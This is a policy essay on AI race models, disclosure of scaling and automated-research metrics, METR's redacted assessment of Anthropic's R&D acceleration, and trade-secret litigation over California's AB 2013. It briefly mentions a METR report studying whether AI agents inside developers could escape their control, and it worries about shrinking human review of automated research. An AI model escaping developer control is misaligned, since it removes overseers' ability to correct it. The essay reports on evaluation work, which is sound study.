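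If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs to worry only about the team in second place. Let Δ be the capability gap between them, and let s now be the leader's safety level. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth just under s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still have the second team give up. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, that level is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

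Averaging over all possible capabilities for two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest, but keeping capabilities private isn't always safer than full openness. In the last row of the table, where enmity is low and capability counts for less, full openness reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries. If openness halved enmity (e) when μ is 2, the risk in the table would fall from 33% to 23%, even though every team would know more about the others.

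These results depend on the assumptions that the race happens only once, that the winner takes everything, and that a team can gain ground only by cutting safety. Real companies compete repeatedly and can also gain ground by buying chips, and a close second place is worth a great deal of money.

"Capability" in this model belongs to a particular team, so the last column of the table is about company-level information. Industry-level metrics also matter, because they can help a team judge its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A scaling law supplies much of that missing knowledge. In this model, learning one's own capability raises the danger more than learning everyone else's does. But frontier developers already have scaling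 laws, so publishing them would raise the danger only for companies that don't, and the answer again depends on IFP's first premise.

### When transparency undoes an agreement to stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms that can each decide to stop. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops, which is permanent. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end all profits at any moment. The model focuses on the stage at which each firm wants to stop only if the other does too.

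If both firms are rational and each can immediately see when the other stops, the race ends in time in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of plans that neither firm would want to change given the other's. A firm that stops at the critical point knows that its rival will see this and then find it best to stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then add two complications. News of a stop arrives after a random delay, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Shorter delays affect the firms in two ways:

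- *Stopping together* becomes harder. A firm that is supposed to stop at an agreed time can instead carry on until it has seen the other stop. With slow news, this means running the risk of disaster for a long time. Fast news makes waiting cheap, so both firms wait and neither stops.
- *Stopping first* becomes more attractive, because a rational rival will notice quickly and follow.

In one worked example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Time is in units of the average wait for a disaster if the race continues:

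| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Outcome if both firms are in fact rational |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 | Neither ever stops |
| 0.33 | The chance that neither ever stops is at most 66% |
| Close to 0 | The chance that neither ever stops is at most 30% |

Better transparency first rules out an agreement to stop and then makes stopping possible again, but only within a narrow range of trust. In the example, each firm has to put the chance that its rival is rational between roughly 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never rules out stopping and eventually makes it more likely. Below about 5%, both firms race forever no matter how fast the news travels. These boundaries depend on the numbers chosen for the example, so they don't show how much real companies need to trust each other.

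In a related argument, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between countries to build superintelligence as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to stop as long as it expects the other to stop. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough to make each side confident that the other is likely enough to stop. Fudenberg and Koh add that the speed of verification also matters, and that making it modestly faster could backfire at intermediate levels of trust.

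Their model depends heavily on the assumption that stopping is permanent. They note that if firms could start again, the threat to resume racing might help them stop earlier, but could also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise stop.

Clark, in *Import AI 468*, takes the paper as support for sharing information about the state of companies' AI development, along with tools to check it. That goes further than the paper's model, in which "transparency" means only how soon a firm notices that its rival has stopped. Up-to-date company figures on the compute going into research, or on how fast AI is speeding it up, might reveal whether Google had paused a training run, but a general scaling law for RLVR would not.

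Industry-level metrics could still affect when the firms want to stop. In one version of the model, the latest point at which they stop is

T = (1/κ) × ln((b + γ/2)/λ₀)

where b is the rate at which the total prize grows as technology improves, γ measures how much a firm's share depends on being ahead, λ₀ is the initial risk of disaster and κ is how fast that risk grows. With b = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the firms stop at T = 3.5. If a newly published scaling law convinced both of them that b was really 0.6, they would continue to 4.3. Neither would have gained on the other, but both would have gone further into danger. Evidence that the returns were smaller than they had thought would make them stop sooner.

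## Company figures on automated research

Rivals mostly don't know how far Anthropic or OpenAI has automated its own research, so a company that publishes the figures tells them something new. IFP's third premise is that the public's need for the figures outweighs the harm of informing rivals. The most direct test of that premise so far came in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let outside evaluators study its internal data and then decided how much of it they could publish.

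### Why outsiders want the figures

In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on automated AI R&D for people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme acceleration was, but most agreed that it was possible and that governments should prepare. The workshop report describes a scenario in which research speeds up enormously inside a company while outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems start operating in the world. Researchers often use new models before the public can, so released products give a late and incomplete picture of progress inside companies.

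The report gives two reasons to worry about this. As AI does more of the research, people will probably review less of it, because there will be more to review and competition will push companies to move fast. Everyone, including the researchers, will also have less time to notice and respond to a dangerous new ability.

CSET admits that better figures might not settle the argument. Some participants expected rapid progress towards full automation, and others expected progress to level off much earlier. Because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works, they can draw opposite conclusions from the same number. If AI writes 90% of a company's code, the first group sees the start of a feedback loop, while the second sees a better tool, like the modern programming languages that replaced machine code.

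Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose information about the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of the models they use internally. To limit the risk to a company's research strategy, they propose that companies report some of this information privately to regulators and publish trends instead of amounts.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

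METR called its access "unprecedented" in a passage reprinted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The team saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and test scores for unreleased models. It also saw Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, as well as the company's forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

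Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025:

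| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| The team's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. The result also depends on how the analyst assumes task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

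Scores for unreleased models considerably affected the estimate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. Anthropic allowed METR to publish these scores, even though no rival could have measured them.

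METR was less sure what caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

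### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are among the parts missing from the public version. The public can therefore read the 80% figure but not the reasoning behind it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

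METR's report includes a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises the second group as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Their contents are secret, but their names suggest what kind of information they are:

| What METR could not describe | Probable kind of information | What a rival might learn |
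|---|---|---|
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Company-level metric | Whether Anthropic's methods are improving faster than its own |
| Key intermediate measures | Company-level metric, possibly part of a method | Which early signs Anthropic uses to judge its work |
| Details of bottlenecks | Company-level, though rivals may face the same ones | Which problems to fix first |
| Details of forecasts | Company-level plans | How good Anthropic expects its next models to be |

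Most of the list looks like the company-level information that the third premise covers. Nothing in it is clearly a training recipe. Nor is anything clearly an industry-level metric, so the redactions do not count against IFP's first premise.

*Estimates of algorithmic progress* are close to the breakdown of each company's progress in effective compute that IFP explicitly asks for. They are also the hardest redaction to justify, at least if they are simple rates, because a rival would learn from them how fast a company's methods are improving but not what the methods are. Moonshot volunteered a figure of this kind when it reported that Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

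The case for redacting intermediate measures is stronger. If Anthropic has invented a measurement that predicts early in training how good a model will be, describing it would reveal a method, whereas reporting a score on a familiar scale would reveal only a result. Alibaba's Qwen team has said that lacking such a test is its biggest bottleneck.

METR wrote that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing the sensitive information. A growth rate would be easy to describe without revealing it, so at least some of the redacted evidence is probably more specific than a single number.

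Details of bottlenecks matter to both rivals and the public. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. A government trying to judge how much time it has would want to see the analysis, and a competitor could use it to learn which obstacles Anthropic had already removed.

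Information of this kind can also help a rival more than a single training method would, because speeding up research adds to its progress every year, while a method gives a one-off gain. If the missing details let a competitor do research 10% faster, it would gain an extra 1.2 months of progress each year, measured at its old pace. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can say whether 10% is realistic. The figure could be close to zero, since a company with different code, staff and chips may have different bottlenecks.

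Publishing all the evidence might not have ended the debate. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. CSET had warned of this, although here the people who disagreed had seen the data.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its own models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered the August edition, in which the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR read a longer, private version.

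The private version expressed less certainty. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under 2 and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's numbers that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

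The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at about this level. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

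Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out its uncertainty. It is difficult to see how a competitor could have used that uncertainty, since changing "not yet by a factor of 2" to "probably a little under 2, but possibly more" reveals no method, budget or plan. Competition might explain why Anthropic withheld the data behind the estimate, but it doesn't explain why the sentence omitted the uncertainty.

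Earlier statements had a similar weakness. METR observed that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

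When another model, Mythos Preview, was a large improvement, Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research and not from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* criticizes the company for not sharing the details. Readers had to take Anthropic's word for this, and they now have to trust METR's judgment that AI has caused most of the later speed-up.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research made a more modest request. It asked Anthropic to disclose the question used in a staff productivity survey and how long people had spent answering it. It also asked Anthropic to state precisely how much leading figures at the company thought AI was speeding up the work, even if some of their reasons had to be redacted. The wording of a survey question has almost no value to a rival, and without it nobody can tell what "four times as productive"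 means.

### What Anthropic published by choice

Anthropic has also released figures voluntarily. In a September post on the pace of development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic said it released the figures because the world was considering a slowdown of frontier development and the public needed more information to consider it.

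Anthropic also reported, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Companies have to tell investors about important facts in a filing, unlike in a blog post, but Anthropic could still choose which numbers to use.

Anthropic's view on whether it had met its own safety threshold became public in the same way. On 6 November, Cotra quoted the filing's statement that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had published its assessment five days before the amendment, but no public evidence shows whether it influenced the change.

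These disclosures already cover several items that IFP wants disclosed, including how much research AI performs and how a company divides its compute. By publishing them, Anthropic has shown that a frontier developer can bear the commercial cost of disclosing those items. It still withholds evidence about how much progress this work produces.

One kind of number is a poor guide to the other:

| Measure | Size of the increase |
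|---|---|
| Daily code per engineer, third quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | More than 45 times |
| Staff's average estimate of how much faster the best internal model makes them | About 12 times |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, by METR's judgment | About 2 times |

The figures cover different periods and were produced by different methods, and METR treated the staff estimate, which comes from informal emoji polls, as very loose evidence. Even so, a company can write 45 times as much code and still have to wait for the same training runs, so a reader who knew only the code figure could easily have imagined a much greater acceleration than METR found.

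A competitor that was unsure whether to reorganise its research around AI agents now knows, from figures Anthropic chose to publish, that Anthropic did so and that its progress roughly doubled. This may be the most useful thing a rival could learn without being told a method. The redactions withhold the details that would help a competitor do the same thing faster.

### What outsiders can work out

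Analysts have used simple models to estimate what companies don't report. Thomas Kwa of METR, for example, used Anthropic's published figure on code output to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's researchers. He noted that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Cotra worked backwards from METR's figure, a doubling in the pace of progress. Growth in training compute had not sped up, so better methods had to account for all of the increase. If compute had accounted for a third of the earlier progress, methods would now have to be improving 2.5 times as fast as before, and if it had accounted for half, 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

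Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the relationship is:

rate of finding methods ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Labour then has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times, if compute for experiments keeps to its old trend. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, which brings it close to the staff's guess of 12. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimate depends on assumptions about Anthropic's research that the company could test with its unpublished data.

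Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which produces the finished models, but not in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reasons to increase the latter. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. Once AI writes the code, researchers have many more experiments to run and need chips for all of them.

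The formula he uses gives labour slightly more weight:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also increases its R&D compute K-fold. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. The other 20% remains unexplained.

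To double progress, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive if R&D compute stayed on its old trend, but only twice as productive if compute also doubled.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the calculation assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same, which is probably false, because a company short of chips has to buy more or take them from training and customers. If the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, Anthropic would have added much less compute and AI's share would return to 80%. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. But for this delay to bring the share back to 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe.

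The two sides may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made experiments so easy to set up, neither gain would have happened without AI, and it is fair to credit AI with both. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a government that wants to know what it could restrict. If R&D compute accounts for more than a third of the acceleration, limiting it could slow progress considerably, and he favours regulations that do so.

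Knowing how much Anthropic's R&D compute grew between October 2025 and October 2026 would narrow the disagreement. The September post can't show that growth because it covers the company's compute allocation at only one point in time. Total spending is a rough guide at best. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes the cost of serving customers.

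Anthropic could publish the missing figure as an index, with October 2025 set at 100 and the actual amounts left out. Rivals would learn how much its research compute had grown in relative terms, which they could already partly infer from its spending. IFP's third premise looks strongest in cases like this, because the figure would improve public understanding and give competitors little they could use.

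### Sensitive data or too much secrecy

There is good evidence that Anthropic redacts selectively. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic therefore let the same evaluator publish evidence on an embarrassing subject, but was much more restrictive about how fast its research was moving and why, as one would expect if that information is valuable to competitors.

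A company with something to hide could also, more easily, have chosen not to invite METR. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report. That is reasonable, because companies that expect an evaluator to publish everything will show it less, and METR reached its conclusions partly because it could see data that Anthropic would never have released.

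The report was useful even in censored form. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who follow the subject most closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Company insiders had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating, but many people began to believe it only when an outside organisation with access to the data said the same. This supports IFP's claim that the public has a lot to gain.

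But there are also signs that Anthropic withholds too much. The cautious wording of the August risk report protected no obvious secret. According to Bot Mutiny, before METR reached any conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities and safety. METR could have reported the answer as a rough percentage.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded this argument without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

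METR is the main source on what Anthropic removed, but it has a reason to soften its criticism. It has said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. None of this suggests that METR's findings are wrong.

The incentives favour secrecy even if everyone at the company is honest. Suppose that publishing a figure would cost Anthropic $10 million in lost advantage and be worth $100 million to the public through better policy. Anthropic would bear the whole cost and receive only a small part of the benefit, so a company that looked only at its own interests would redact the figure. Publishing by mistake is also harder to correct than withholding by mistake, because Anthropic can release a withheld figure later but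 can't take back a published one.

In late November the chair of the House of Commons business committee, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White 2026). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called the decision "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". The case for letting a legislature see such evidence in private is separate from the case for making it public.

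To make this trade-off well, Anthropic would also need to know whether other developers already have what it redacts, because that affects how much the information could speed them up. Anthropic can't see what OpenAI or Google have internally. METR has examined internal information from all three companies, so it may be better placed than any of them to notice when one is withholding something its rivals already know.

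## Trade secrets and disclosure laws

Anthropic defended its redactions by saying the information was commercially sensitive, and IFP accepts that company-level figures are commercially sensitive too. Information is *commercially sensitive* if disclosing it would lower its holder's expected profits. That loss can be large even if nobody's models improve, so it is a poor guide to whether disclosure would change who has the most capable models.

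Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue publishes its average cost per query. Large customers see the profit margin and bargain prices down by 1%. The company loses $200 million a year in revenue, but the disclosure doesn't help any rival in either country train a better model.

The reverse can happen when a company has no use for something it knows. Suppose an American developer learns how to train efficiently on chips with slow connections between them, then buys enough fast chips to abandon the method. Publishing it would not hurt the developer, but it might save months for a Chinese company limited to slower chips. A company that considered only its profits would guard the cost figure and might well publish the method, while a government worried about the national lead would rather it publish the figure and keep the method secret.

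Many trade secret disputes are between companies in the same country. xAI sued OpenAI over code and eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case because asking new hires about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The outcome mattered to both companies, but the knowledge would have stayed in the United States either way.

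### What counts as a trade secret

US federal law protects business, scientific and technical information of almost any kind if it meets two conditions. The law professor John Villasenor set them out for a House subcommittee (Villasenor (2025), in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*):

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has economic value, "actual or potential", because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means, such as their own experiments.

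The second condition depends on what competitors know, so a fact that every frontier developer has measured for itself is not a trade secret, even if nobody has published it. The legal test is therefore close to IFP's first premise.

If a company has taken reasonable precautions, the test probably gives these results:

| Information | Could rivals readily learn it? | Is it valuable because it is secret? | Likely a trade secret? |
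|---|---|---|---|
| General scaling law | Yes, if it is the familiar kind for pre-training | Only to a company whose rivals lack it | Usually not, but a new one could be |
| Company's compute split | No, though they may have estimates | Yes, if it is recent and precise | Probably, until the company publishes it |
| Failed experiment | Not without repeating it | Yes, because knowing about it saves the cost of trying | Probably |
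| Bare fact that a capability exists | Not before a release or announcement | Yes, if it would change what rivals attempt | Possibly, but not for long |

A scaling law is the hardest of these to classify. Meta's study of reinforcement learning took more than 400,000 chip-hours, and a result that takes that much computing to measure is hardly "readily" available. The Chinchilla allocation rule would probably have qualified as a trade secret in early 2022, before DeepMind published it, and precise constants for RLVR could qualify today. IFP says that "most or all" frontier developers understand the industry-level metrics. If only most do, a court could still find that some of those metrics are trade secrets.

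A company can even own a trade secret it doesn't understand. Villasenor imagines an AI system that has changed its own algorithm so much that no employee knows how it works. He argues that the algorithm can still be a trade secret, because the law requires that other people not know it but doesn't require the owner to understand it. The same reasoning would apply to a training method that an AI agent discovered and no researcher has studied. But to sue someone for stealing such a secret, the company would have to describe it in some detail.

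AI companies rely on trade-secret law because copyright and patents protect so little of what they know. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, which model weights lack, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a bare description of a new algorithm. Much of AI progress comes from better data, heavy spending on compute, and know-how, and only trade-secret law protects these. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once published, so companies have a strong reason to stay silent about anything that might qualify.

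Companies also have little reason to be selective about what they call a trade secret. Hattingh notes that courts often decide whether something qualifies only after someone challenges the claim, so until then companies gain by treating doubtful cases as secret. The trade secret label alone is therefore weak evidence that disclosure would help a rival.

Trade secret law forbids engineers who leave a company to take its algorithms, but it lets them use the general knowledge and skill they gained there. A researcher who remembers that reinforcement learning should get a larger share of the training budget as budgets grow could probably use that at a new job, but probably could not use the exact settings of a training run.

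### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on 12 topics. These include who owns or supplied the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether and why it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law covers models released since January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

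xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that, by its own account, gave away no secrets. But it feared that California would demand more, and it asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued.

In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and amount of its training data and in how its engineers clean it. It argued that rivals who learned of a source they lacked would immediately try to acquire it. For example, it said that many developers might train on federal and state court websites, but that the few who also used less obvious sources of legal text, such as the website Justia or the Government Publishing Office, could end up with a better legal model.

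The argument about an unusual data source is reasonable, since a rival that hears of the idea can easily copy it. The argument about dataset size is weaker. A rival needs both the parameter count and the token count to estimate training compute, and AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the parameter count. It also lets them give a range for the size of datasets that keep changing. If xAI reported between 10 and 100 trillion tokens, even a rival that knew the model's parameter count could narrow its training compute only to a tenfold range. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their token counts voluntarily.

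The law requires only a general summary, which also limits what anyone could learn. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that xAI could state that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries. Competitors would learn almost nothing from OpenAI's, which lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

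Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue because it faced a credible risk of enforcement, but found that it had not shown it was likely to win. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI also conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the judge as accepting that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". He objected that xAI had described the industry in general and not its own secrets.

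xAI came closer on free speech. It argued that the First Amendment prevents California from forcing it to speak about its data. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that this argument would succeed, but suspending a law requires a likelihood. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate, because they help people compare products.

xAI's failure to point to anything specific is at least mild evidence that a general summary would do it little harm. It is not proof, because it is hard to show that something is a valuable secret without revealing it. But courts can issue protective orders that keep the details of a secret confidential, and xAI's own motion cites courts that have done so for AI training data.

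The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The company argued that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) opposes the company, comparing the summary to an ingredient label and noting that the law does not require anyone to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code.

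The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its decision will settle only whether California must stop enforcing the law against xAI for now. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeals court rules, and AB 2013 remains in force.

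### When disclosure takes property

xAI's trade-secret claim rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. The clause is most familiar from cases about land. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to trade secrets.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides in order to sell them. For part of the time it was submitting data, the law guaranteed secrecy. The Court held that if the EPA disclosed data submitted under that guarantee, it had to compensate Monsanto. But disclosing data submitted after Congress had removed the guarantee was not a taking of Monsanto's property. A company's rights can therefore depend on whether it had good reason to expect secrecy when it submitted the information.

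In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products to protect public health. Hattingh notes that the state had not explicitly promised secrecy, but the court inferred a promise from America's long tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their recipes secret.

The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys all its value, which makes it a taking automatically. The other would have reserved that rule for land and applied a test that weighs three factors:

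- how much economic harm the rule does to the owner
- whether the rule upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably based its investment
- the character of the government's action, including its public purpose

xAI made both arguments. Hattingh doubts the first, because he knows of no case in which a company has won an automatic taking of trade secrets. For the second, he thinks xAI could hardly have assumed in 2023 that a new industry would stay unregulated. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which companies are free to refuse. He considers that argument much weaker for models released before the law existed, since their developers can no longer choose to stay out.

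How much the Takings Clause restricts disclosure of AI training depends on the kind of information. A scaling law that every competitor knows is not a trade secret, so forcing a company to publish it takes no property. A failed experiment or an unpublished method may well be property. The constitutional objection is therefore strongest for the information that would most help a rival. It doesn't apply to IFP's main recommendation, voluntary publication, because the government takes nothing from a company that chooses to publish.

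A dispute over drug-price disclosure could also change the law for AI companies. Oregon requires drugmakers to report data behind some of their prices, and the state may publish their trade secrets if it decides this is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law by two votes to one. The industry's trade association then asked the Supreme Court whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect the law to protect their trade secrets from being taken (PhRMA (2026)). In June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's views before deciding whether to take the case (Scherer (2026), *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*).

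Even if the Oregon ruling stands, it may not help California much against AI companies, because AI has not been a highly regulated industry. Hattingh sees this as a reason for states to set their rules early, before developers can claim a tradition of secrecy like the tobacco companies'. Musser suggests that lawmakers also create a way to compensate companies, such as arbitration over what a secret was worth. Massachusetts had no way to compensate companies, and the court struck down its whole law. The Supreme Court approved of arbitration in Monsanto's case.

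### What current laws require about training

Other laws have avoided the dispute over property by letting companies withhold trade secrets, or by sending sensitive details to officials and not to the public. The main ones compare like this:

| Rule | What it requires about training and scaling | Who receives it | What companies can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | A general summary of training data | The public | No exception for trade secrets |
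| California SB 53 | Nothing specific, since it concerns safety plans, risk assessments and incidents | The public, and a state emergency office for incidents and risks from internal use | Trade secrets, and details that affect security |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing specific, since it is close to SB 53 | The public, and state officials for incidents | Trade secrets |
| EU AI Act | Architecture, size, training methods, data and training compute, plus a public summary of the data | EU officials on request, and the public for the summary | Everything except the summary |
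| EU Code of Practice | A standard form for the same facts, plus safety reports | EU officials, with public summaries of safety reports where needed | Commercially sensitive details |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Rough estimates suggest that it covers GPT-6 Astra but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used about a tenth of the threshold in pre-training. SB 53 requires no one to reveal how they train, so covering American leaders but not their closest Chinese followers doesn't harm the American lead.

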